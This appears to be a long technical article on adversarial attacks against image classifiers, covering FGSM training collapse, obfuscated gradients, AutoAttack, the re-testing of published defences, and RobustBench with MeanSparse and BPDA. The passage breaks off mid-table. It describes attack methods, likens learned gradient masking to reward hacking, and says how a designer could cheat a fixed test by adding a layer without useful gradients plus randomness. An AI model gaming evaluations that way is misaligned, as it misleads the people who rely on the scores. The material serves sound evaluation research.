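| One step, random start | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 39.4% |

Someone who tested only with FGSM would conclude that the first network was far more robust. Its FGSM accuracy is higher than its clean accuracy. It classifies 84.4% of the test images correctly both before and after the attack, and roughly another 11% correctly only after it. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation carries information about the label, which the network has probably learned to use.

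### Correct at eight levels, wrong at two

Kim and colleagues call the underlying geometry decision boundary distortion. As a photograph of a dog is perturbed further in the FGSM direction, a distorted network might classify it as a dog at first, as a cat between one and three levels, and as a dog again from four levels to eight. FGSM tests only the last point, so the image counts as robust. But the decision boundary is at most one level away, so the image should count as an error at 8/255.

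They measured distortion on images that the network classifies correctly both when clean and after a full FGSM step. It is the share of those images for which

f(x + k · ε · sign(∇ₓ L)) ≠ y for some k between 0 and 1

where f is the predicted class. They estimated it by testing 100 points along each image's path. Distortion stayed at zero throughout training with two-step PGD and with TRADES. With single-step training, it appeared when PGD accuracy collapsed and disappeared during the temporary recovery.

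Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested steps of 20%, 60% and 100% of the full FGSM length, or 1.6, 4.8 and 8 levels. Accuracy was lowest at the full length before the collapse, as expected, but at 20% in every epoch after it. When they tested more closely spaced lengths, accuracy reached its minimum at about 20% and then rose as the step grew.

They also measured boundary distance with DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and moves towards it. The average ℓ2 distance dropped suddenly at the collapse. *SORA* reports the same pattern, which it calls "epsilon overfitting", for a network trained at 8/255. The network's FGSM accuracy falls sharply at 2/255 but remains high at 6/255.

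These experiments mostly follow the FGSM direction. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) reports related evidence from an attack that averages the signs of several gradients. If the signs agree at every step, the attack ends at a corner of the cube, where the perturbation has its maximum ℓ2 length, but if they change, the moves partly cancel and the perturbation is shorter. On robust networks, the perturbations had nearly the maximum length. During FGSM training, their average length fell at the same time as PGD accuracy. Even a two-step version of the attack showed this drop in length, although it fooled the network on only 16% of images.

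### Is distortion the cause?

Kim and colleagues suggest that distortion may cause the collapse. But in the batch-by-batch results, PGD accuracy had already reached zero when short FGSM steps began to do more damage than long ones, so distortion might be a late symptom. However, average accuracy at three step lengths could miss narrow intervals of error that 100 test points per image would find.

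Robust accuracy can collapse without distortion. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained a network on a single iteration of DeepFool, which chooses a different step length for each image. PGD accuracy began to fall around epoch 36 and reached about zero by epoch 65, but longer steps remained more damaging than shorter ones throughout. The training perturbations had become too small to be useful, which cannot happen with FGSM because its perturbations have a fixed length.

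Collapse also depends on the training images. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* found that, as the step size increased, networks trained on the CIFAR-10 subsets with large gradients collapsed first.

### Random starts and stronger noise

The random-start method first shifts each colour value by a random amount within the radius, then takes an FGSM step and clips the result to the permitted range. If the random shift moves the red value from 100 to 95, a step of eight levels takes it to 103. If the shift moves it to 103, the step takes it to 111, and clipping brings it back to 108. Training therefore includes some points inside the cube.

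Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that a random start does not prevent catastrophic overfitting. They argued that it helps mainly by making the perturbations smaller. With a step of eight levels, the average change to a colour value is six levels instead of eight. In their experiments, plain FGSM failed at radii above 6/255 and the random-start version failed above 9/255. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, with a different training schedule and step size, found limits of 5/255 and 8/255. The customary CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is just beyond the limit for plain FGSM and close to the limit for random starts.

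Smaller perturbations cannot be the whole explanation. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli left out the clipping, the average change went back up to eight levels, but training now worked at radii up to 11/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 also rose from 43.57% to 47.56% under a 50-step PGD attack. A later method, N-FGSM, also omits the clipping and draws its noise from a range wider than ε.

Raising the training radius does not help FGSM either. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found no gain in robustness with or without a random start, because both versions collapse. Multi-step training does gain some robustness from a larger radius.

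### Straighter gradients and shorter steps

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random nearby point differ in direction. When the two agree, the loss is closer to linear and a single step better approximates the worst point. The penalty requires a slow second pass through the network's gradients. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, GradAlign took 13.6 hours, longer than the seven-step PGD training that single-step methods are supposed to replace.

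Kim and colleagues instead test several points along the FGSM direction. With three checkpoints, the network classifies the image at one third, two thirds and the full length of the step. Training then uses the first point the network misclassifies, or the full step if it classifies all three correctly. Training this way removed the distortion, took 3.9 hours and reached 32.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Gradually increasing a radius shared by all images did not prevent the collapse, even when the average perturbation was equally large, so the step length has to suit the individual image.

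*SORA* varies the step length too, based on how curved the loss has recently been. It measures curvature by comparing the gradient used to create the attack with the gradient at the attacked image. Training already computes almost everything needed for this comparison, so it adds very little computation. In one run, the two gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy became visible.

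### Changing the norm during training

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, started from the observation that the collapse is common in ℓ∞ training and much rarer in ℓ2 training. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient value, so a colour value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. With g for the gradient, their more general step is

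δ = ε · sign(g) · (|g| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

At p = 2 the step follows the gradient itself, and as p grows it approaches FGSM. Their method chooses p separately for each image, using a measure of how many colour values carry the gradient:

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

If 768 of the 3,072 values have gradients of equal size and the rest have tiny but nonzero gradients, PR₁ is about 768. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is √(PR₁/3,072), which here is about 0.5, so FGSM's direction is about 60 degrees from the gradient. PR₁ drops sharply when catastrophic overfitting begins. The method lowers p when the gradient is concentrated.

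Mehouachi and Jabari trained a separate large CIFAR-10 network for each method and radius, and tested it with AutoAttack at the radius used in training:

| Radius | FGSM | Random start | N-FGSM | Adaptive norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.72% | 71.47% | 73.14% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 61.58% | 54.85% | 59.81% | 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 35.77% | 41.65% | 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 30.17% | 32.13% |
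| 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 22.50% | 25.89% |

At 8/255, the FGSM network had the highest clean accuracy of the four, 84.89%. The failure also occurs on the larger images of ImageNet, where FGSM training kept 25.86% robust accuracy at 4/255 but only 0.08% at 6/255.

The 35.77% figure for random starts is uncertain because another of their tables lists the same method at 0.00% at 8/255 under 50-step PGD. That attack is usually a weaker test than AutoAttack, so the two figures almost certainly come from different training runs. Kim and colleagues also measured 0.0% for random starts after 200 epochs. At this radius, the training schedule and step size can determine whether the method works at all.

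### Results from 2026

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained CIFAR-10 models with more than 20 methods, using the same 18-layer architecture and schedule and three random seeds for each method. The best single-step methods almost matched PGD training. NuAT, which penalises inconsistent outputs near an image, reached 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, and LIET, which removes label information during training, reached 49.99%. PGD training with weight averaging, which smooths the network's parameters over time, reached 50.49% but took more than twice as long.

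Plain FGSM scored 37.28% in the same benchmark, compared with the 0.00% above, because Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that does best against PGD on 1,000 held-out images. They therefore test FGSM as it was before any collapse. Stopping early preserves some robustness but requires regular testing with the stronger attack.

Single-step methods still give unstable results. ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.46% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce those figures. NuAT, the best single-step method on CIFAR-10, fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where PGD training with weight averaging scored 26.90%.

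Mehouachi and Jabari later ran their method in this benchmark, where it reached 49.62% on CIFAR-10 when combined with a noisy start and a penalty for inconsistent outputs. With both additions but the ordinary FGSM step, one of three runs collapsed. On CIFAR-100, training with the adaptive norm but without the additions collapsed late at the setting chosen for CIFAR-10, so the adaptive norm also needs tuning.

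### Accuracy cannot rise with the radius

Every perturbation of at most 2/255 is also at most 8/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius. If an attack succeeds less often at 8/255 than at 2/255, it has missed adversarial examples at the larger radius that it found at the smaller one.

The version of this check that needs the least computation compares robust accuracy with clean accuracy, which is robust accuracy at radius zero. Kim and colleagues' collapsed network fails it because its accuracy was higher under FGSM (95.1%) than on clean images (84.5%). On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 49.0% and 26.2%.

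A tester can also correct the score by counting an image as an error at 8/255 if any smaller perturbation fooled the network. For the collapsed CIFAR-10 network, counting errors on the clean images lowers the score from 95.1% to 84.4%, still far above the true value. Adding intermediate step lengths would lower it further. Comparing results image by image is better than comparing averages, because in an average, an image that becomes easier at the larger radius can cancel out one that becomes harder.

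A network can pass this check without being robust. The network trained on DeepFool steps passed along the tested directions, yet its PGD accuracy was about zero. The FGSM network would have shown no clear violation between batches 140 and 392, while it was losing its robustness. Kim and colleagues' remedy removes errors at intermediate step lengths, but in Pan and Yao's benchmark its accuracy was 51.46% under 50-step PGD and only 38.33% under AutoAttack. Switching between the same two attacks lowered accuracy by less than four points for PGD training with weight averaging.

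## AutoAttack and the re-testing of published defences

PGD and AutoAttack can give very different robust accuracies even for networks that have not collapsed. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 networks that Mehouachi and Jabari trained with their adaptive norm averaged 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Because the radius was the same, about nine points of the PGD score came from the weakness of the attack. AutoAttack became the standard test after several years in which better attacks repeatedly broke published defences.

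### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from papers accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. The papers claimed robustness against a white-box attacker, who knows the network, its weights and how the defence works. Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

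PGD follows the gradient, so a defence can make it fail by disrupting the gradient, without moving any decision boundary. Some networks learn to do this during training. In other cases the design of the defence makes it inevitable. Athalye and colleagues called these cases obfuscated gradients and identified three kinds.

A gradient is shattered when it is missing or wrong, usually because some operation has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, such as 1111110000 for 0.66. A slightly different value usually gives the same row, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

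Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. One defence resized each image to a random size and padded it at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, because the gradient of such a chain is a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.5, for example, multiply to less than 10⁻³⁰. PixelDefend creates a long chain by using a generative model to rebuild the image one pixel at a time before classification.

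For layers without a usable slope, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, which substitutes a similar smooth function when computing gradients. This worked against PixelDefend. For random defences, they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws. Ten draws per step were enough to reduce accuracy to 0% for stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Its inventors had tested it with only a single gradient step.

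Some of the other results, all for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (about 7.9/255), were:

| Defence | Data | Claimed | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The result in the second row is worse than it looks, because plain adversarial training without the encoding scored 47%. The encoded network was trained against a weak attack, so its training did not include the examples that a stronger attack finds. The original paper already contained a warning sign, since adversarial examples borrowed from a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack with full knowledge of the defence left it at 80%.

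Adversarial training itself survived, as did a variant of it that made a much smaller claim.

### Advice that became a checklist

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of gradient masking. Two are that a larger radius does not increase the attack's success rate and that an unlimited radius does not bring it to 100%. The other three are a single-step attack that beats an iterative one, a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one, and random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

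The 2019 guidelines from Carlini and colleagues added many more checks. They advise testers to see whether doubling the number of iterations helps the attack, never to rely only on the attack used in training, and to combine attacks image by image. If two attacks each fool the network on half of the images, true robust accuracy could be 50% or zero, depending on whether they succeed on the same half.

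Carlini and colleagues' guidelines put the most weight on adaptive attacks. Researchers have tuned existing attacks on existing defences, so there is a good chance that their default settings will work badly on a new one. Carlini and colleagues called their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warned readers not to follow it blindly.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) describe a trend of using the five signs as sufficient proof that a defence does not depend on masking. They object that the signs do not cover every case of masking, and they are particularly concerned with defences that inject random noise into the network.

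By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack of some kind. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

One of the thirteen defences tried to detect adversarial images by adding noise and measuring how much the class scores changed. It could catch PGD images, which the classifier labels with unusually high confidence, and images from minimum-norm attacks, which lie so close to a boundary that noise changes the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues moved each image's scores towards those of an ordinary image from another class and made those scores stable under noise. The detection rate fell from the claimed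 71.4% to 0%, and every attack still fooled the classifier.

Another defence, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image alters which values are kept, and the output jumps. The loss therefore jumps too, and its gradient describes only the small region around the image before the next jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. Accuracy at 8/255 fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for an ordinarily trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. The second result suggests that k-WTA had undermined the adversarial training as well.

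They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

### An automatic test

The following month, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed an automatic test anyway, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines got their evaluations wrong, and they blamed the need to retune attacks for each defence. AutoAttack has fixed settings, so evaluators can't weaken it by tuning it badly. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

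AutoAttack runs four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that sets its own step size. The others are FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and Square, which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

### How APGD chooses its step size

Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout. The search keeps jumping over the best points if the step is too large and stays near its start if the step is too small. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually stops improving after a few iterations, so a long run of PGD may be no stronger than a short one.

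APGD begins with a step of 2ε. At ε = 8/255 that is 16 levels, enough to cross the whole permitted range in one move. With a budget of 100 iterations, it reviews its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of them. At each review it halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The last review left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since.

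APGD keeps its step size at 16 levels only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. Whenever it halves the step size, it also restarts from the best point found so far. The early iterations therefore explore the whole permitted range, and the later ones refine the best result. Each move keeps a quarter of the previous one as momentum.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for PGD, has a weakness that a network can exploit by accident. Let z be the network's class scores, p the probabilities computed from them, and y the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

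(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

When the network gives the correct class a probability p_y close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, and so is the whole expression. Limited-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

A network can reach this state just by scaling up its scores, which doesn't move any decision boundary. Suppose its three highest scores are 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first. Multiplying every score by 100 gives 500, 300 and 100, and raises the probability of the correct class from about 87% to a value that the computer rounds to 100%.

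Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss ("logits" are the class scores):

DLR = − (z_y − highest score among the wrong classes) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the scores 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. For 500, 300 and 100, it is −200/400, also −0.5. Multiplying the scores by a positive constant multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same constant, and adding a constant to all the scores changes neither. Rescaling the scores therefore leaves the loss at each image unchanged, so it cannot hide the gradient.

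On a correctly classified image, the numerator is the gap between the top two scores. Dividing by that same gap would always give −1, so the denominator uses the third-highest score instead of the second.

One CIFAR-10 network in their tests shows how much the loss can matter. It classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy left it at 79.67%, and APGD with a version of the DLR loss took it to 41.16%. Simply dividing the network's scores by a constant also made PGD with cross-entropy far more effective. (Its inventors had reported 43.17%, so they had not relied on an attack with this flaw.)

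Across 43 networks, the new DLR loss lowered average robust accuracy more than APGD's new step rule did. The average was 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD variant with cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with the DLR loss.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which aims at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. This lowered measured accuracy by a further 12 points on some networks.

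### FAB and Square

Like DeepFool, FAB (the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack) treats the boundary as flat at each step. It estimates how far away the boundary between the correct class and a target class t is. For ℓ∞ perturbations the distance to this flat boundary is

(z_y − z_t) / ‖∇(z_y − z_t)‖₁

Multiplying the scores by 100 multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the fraction by 100, so rescaling does not affect FAB either. On the network above, FAB reached 40.73%. But it still needs gradients, and it found no adversarial examples on the k-WTA network.

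Square tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. It needs only the class scores, and AutoAttack allows it 5,000 tries per image. It is the weakest of the four attacks on most CIFAR-10 networks, but it was the strongest on k-WTA, and on MNIST it gave the lowest robust accuracy of any single attack for nearly every network.

None of the four attacks is reliable alone. In their worst cases on these networks, APGD with cross-entropy trailed the best single attack by 89 percentage points, Square by 70 and FAB by 59. APGD with the targeted DLR loss never trailed by more than 12 points.

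### More than 50 networks re-tested

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Of the 49 without random components, 48 scored lower than their papers had claimed. The drop was larger than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and larger than 30 for eight. The one exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original test had used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. Croce and Hein also tested six networks with random components, three of them at two radii. All nine scores were lower than claimed, seven of them by more than 10 points.

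Selected results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 or 0.031 follow. Croce and Hein took the claimed figures from the original papers.

| Defence | Clean | Claimed | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| MMA training | 84.36% | 47.18% | 41.44% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% |
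| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 52.4% | 18.50% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 15.5% | 0.26% |

The main results include 28 such CIFAR-10 networks, with a median drop of about 4 points. The average would be misleading, because eighteen networks lost less than 6 points and the other ten lost more than 11. The original evaluations of the first group used decent attacks that were slightly too weak, while most of the second group had a problem that ordinary PGD could not detect.

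High clean accuracy would have been a fairly good clue that a network's robust accuracy would drop sharply on re-testing. Eight of the ten networks with large drops scored above 89% on clean images, compared with one of the other eighteen. Most of the networks above 89% had only appeared to escape the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

The errors also distorted the top of the ranking the most. Four of the five highest claimed accuracies fell below 37% when re-tested, lower than the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 method. This is expected when people compare methods by a score that contains errors, because the highest scores are disproportionately those with the largest errors in their favour.

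### Adapting to a fixed test

AutoAttack is still the usual test six years after its release. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), a paper on a new type of defence, calls it the standard tool. Redgrave and Czajka argue that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to inflate their own AutoAttack scores, because AutoAttack includes Square, an attack that does not need gradients.

AutoAttack's scores seem accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks. The RobustBench leaderboard has eleven CIFAR-10 entries for which the original researchers ran another attack, MultiTargeted, on top of AutoAttack. It lowered the scores by at most 0.13 points. This evidence is limited because MultiTargeted is itself a gradient attack and would miss some of the same adversarial examples.

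AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of networks with unusual components. RobustBench lists a k-WTA network at 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 7.40% under one restart of APGD and 30 restarts of Square. The lower figure required no new attack, since AutoAttack already contains both and had stopped too early. Tramèr and colleagues reduced a different k-WTA network to 0.16%, which suggests that the 7.40% could fall further.

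A network with a differential-equation block scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, against 66.58% for the adversarially trained network it was built on, so the block seemed to add almost five points. Testers then made adversarial examples on the original network and tried them on the new one, whose accuracy fell to 64.20%.

Anyone can run AutoAttack on each new variant of a defence, so researchers can unintentionally select the variants it is worst at attacking. A designer who wanted to cheat could add a layer without useful gradients, which stops three of the four attacks, and enough randomness to disrupt Square, the gradient-free fourth. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomness in models was the most common reason gradient-free attacks failed.

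### Masking that nobody designed

A network can also learn on its own to defeat attacks. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) compares this to reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the intended task. He plotted the loss along the gradient direction and found that in masked networks it rises steeply near the image, then quickly falls. An attack that takes one long step overshoots the peak, much as in the FGSM-trained networks described earlier.

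Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found masking in one of the most trusted training methods. TRADES minimises

CE(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

where the first term is cross-entropy on the clean image, and KL measures how much the perturbation changes the network's output probabilities. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds:

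| | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Seed B | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Researchers often use a short PGD attack to choose which version of a network to keep. Doing so here would mean keeping seed B, which has higher accuracy than seed A on clean images and under PGD but only about half its robust accuracy. Square reveals the problem because it works better than PGD despite using less information.

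To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained ten networks at each of several settings. They counted a network as masked if its PGD accuracy was at least 8 points above its accuracy under Square. At a learning rate of 0.1, the number of masked networks out of ten was:

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

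Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem at β = 3 but not at β = 1. The problem was also less common on CIFAR-10. The well-known TRADES network in the 2020 re-evaluation lost only 3.35 points, so these results discredit only certain ways of running the method.

Li and colleagues propose that this happens because TRADES trains against an attack on the network's own outputs. The attack is designed to push the clean and perturbed outputs apart, while training pulls them together. Training can achieve this by making the attack fail. In some epochs, accuracy was even higher on attacked training images than on clean ones, the same warning sign seen in FGSM training.

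They could detect the change by measuring how much further the attack could raise the loss if the loss were linear around the attack's final point. The measure is near zero when an attack has nearly reached a maximum. In masked networks it rose sharply while PGD accuracy barely changed. Some networks recovered on their own. The proposed remedy imitates that recovery by adding random noise to the images when the measure passes a threshold.

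### Disrupted gradients as a defence in 2026

Some researchers still regard masking as useful protection. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, rewarding the network when it guessed the right class. On CIFAR-10, this raised a small network's accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2 to 3 points. The gradients had become smaller and kept changing direction.

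In tests, adversarial examples made on an ordinarily trained network still fooled the new one, so such examples still exist and PGD just fails to find them. An attacker would only need to train a substitute network and make the examples on that.

Zou and colleagues therefore recommend combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training. The combination scored 36.27% under APGD with cross-entropy, against 24.87% for adversarial training alone. That attack is a poor test of the benefit because it is the AutoAttack component that gradient masking weakens most. They report that the combination also did best against transferred examples and Square, which masking alone would not explain. Without an attack designed for the combined defence, it is hard to know how much of the 11-point gain is real.

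### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification uses a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into an image by gradually removing the noise, to clean each input before classification. The defence adds noise to the input and then uses the model to remove it, in the hope that this also removes the adversarial perturbation.

Diffusion-based purification combines randomness with a very long chain of computation, two of the three causes of obfuscated gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that AutoAttack fails against such defences for both reasons, and because computing the gradient through the whole chain takes so much memory. Many evaluations had saved memory by using approximate gradients, which *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) showed differ from the exact ones. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, PGD with gradients averaged over random draws fooled the purified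 classifiers more often than AutoAttack did, although AutoAttack had replaced PGD as the standard test and many purification papers had relied on it.

*TARO* (2026), which proposes an improved purification method, reports 0.0% robust accuracy for a standard one under an attack called DiffBreak. But DiffBreak makes smooth, low-frequency changes guided by a measure of visual similarity, and it does not keep to a fixed ℓ∞ radius. The result therefore shows that purification can fail completely under another threat model, but it does not correct the score at 8/255. The direct test used only 64 images, in three trials.

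### Cheaper tests and automated attackers

The compute AutoAttack requires encourages researchers to weaken it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, which gives accuracies about half a percentage point higher than on the leaderboard. The paper argues that comparisons remain fair because every network is tested the same way. That holds if the weaker test raises every network's measured accuracy by the same amount, which is plausible for similar adversarially trained networks but doubtful for unusual ones. Many neighbouring networks on the leaderboard are also separated by less than half a point.

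Adaptive attacks are much more work because they take an expert's time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do that work. One agent broke 75% of simplified defences written as exercises, but only 13% of real published ones. Another, built on a stronger model, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. These results are from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what current agents can do. If agents become good at this, every new defence could face an attack designed for it, and the case against a fixed test would lose much of its practical force.

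### Re-testing at the same radius

The 2018 and 2020 re-evaluations aimed to check published claims, so they used the radii those claims specified. Carlini and colleagues recommend this, since an attack outside the stated limits may be informative but does not refute the defence. Even a perfect attack at 8/255 would therefore leave Model A, whose boundaries all lie at 9/255, with 100% robust accuracy.

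FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, estimates the distance from each image to the decision boundary, but the final score records only whether that distance is within ε.

The MMA-trained network in the table above has the same clean and claimed robust accuracy as the one that Ding and colleagues trained with a maximum distance of 32/255. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 47.18% to 41.44%, below that of ordinary adversarial training. But its main attraction was its robustness at 16/255, which Ding and colleagues measured with PGD attacks. The corrected score at 8/255 doesn't show how much of that advantage would remain under a stronger attack.

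## A RobustBench record reversed by a stronger attack

RobustBench publicly ranks models by their AutoAttack scores. In 2024 a method called MeanSparse raised the highest score on the CIFAR-10 list from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that computes gradients differently reduced the new score to 73.10%, which is lower than the same network's score without MeanSparse. All of these scores are for a radius of 8/255.

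### What the leaderboard ranks

RobustBench keeps a separate list for each data set and norm, and each list uses a single radius. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the radius is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list is the longest, with 98 robust models and one ordinarily trained network for comparison.

To enter a model, researchers need a public paper and must normally share the trained network with the organisers, who run AutoAttack on it themselves. Croce and colleagues also set three conditions:

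- The network's gradient with respect to the image must in general be nonzero. A defence that rounds colour values to a few levels has a zero gradient almost everywhere. That leaves only gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker, or attacks written for that defence.
- The network must be deterministic. Randomness weakens the standard attacks, and the prediction for a single image can differ between runs, so robust accuracy no longer means quite the same thing.
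- Classifying an image must not involve an optimisation loop, because computing gradients through one is very difficult or very expensive.

They exclude defences that break these conditions because such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They admit that the conditions could bias the leaderboard and promise to lift them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded defences.

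The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy from any accepted test. It ranks models by the second figure. On CIFAR-10 the two figures are equal for 82 of the 98 models, but for many of these that may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack.

AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square, its gradient-free attack, lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. Croce and colleagues added the warning after re-testing the k-winners-take-all network.

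### Flattening features near their mean

A feature is one of the many intermediate values that a network computes between the image and the class scores. In *MeanSparse* (2024), Amini and colleagues insert an extra operator after the activation functions of a network that has already had adversarial training. The operator replaces any feature value close to that feature's mean with the mean itself. With μ for the mean and w for the width of the band on either side, it is

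M(a) = μ if |a − μ| ≤ w, and M(a) = a otherwise

The network's weights do not change. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the mean contribute little to ordinary accuracy but help adversarial perturbations pass through the network, so removing these variations should weaken attacks more than it lowers ordinary accuracy.

The operator also changes the gradient. Its slope is zero inside the band, where the output is constant, and one outside it. The gradient that reaches the image is a sum over paths through the network, and each path contributes the product of the slopes along it. A feature inside its band therefore removes every path through that feature from the sum. Other paths still contribute, so a network with MeanSparse still has nonzero gradients in general and meets RobustBench's first condition.

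Amini and colleagues searched for the width w that gave the best robustness score while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged. If w is zero, the operator does nothing. A larger w removes more small variations but also blocks more of the gradient. Both effects can raise the measured score, so a search based only on that score cannot separate them.

### A substitute gradient for one feature

Take a network with one feature, a mean of 2.0 and a band width of 0.3, so that every value from 1.7 to 2.3 becomes 2.0. Say the network classifies an image correctly as long as the gap

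g = 2.5 − M(a)

is positive. For one image a is 2.1, so M(a) is 2.0 and the gap is 0.5. The attacker can change a by up to 0.5 in either direction.

This image isn't robust, because raising a to 2.6 gives a gap of −0.1. But PGD computes the slope of the gap at 2.1, which is zero, so it has no direction in which to move.

BPDA, short for Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, is the remedy that Athalye and colleagues used in 2018 against layers without a usable slope. An attack runs the network forwards to get the class scores and backwards to get the gradient. BPDA keeps the real layer in the forward pass and puts a similar function with a useful slope in the backward pass. For MeanSparse the obvious substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, because M(a) never differs from a by more than w. The identity has a slope of one, so the slope of the gap becomes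 −1 and the attack knows that it should raise a. With steps of 0.1, it proceeds as follows:

| Step | a | M(a) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
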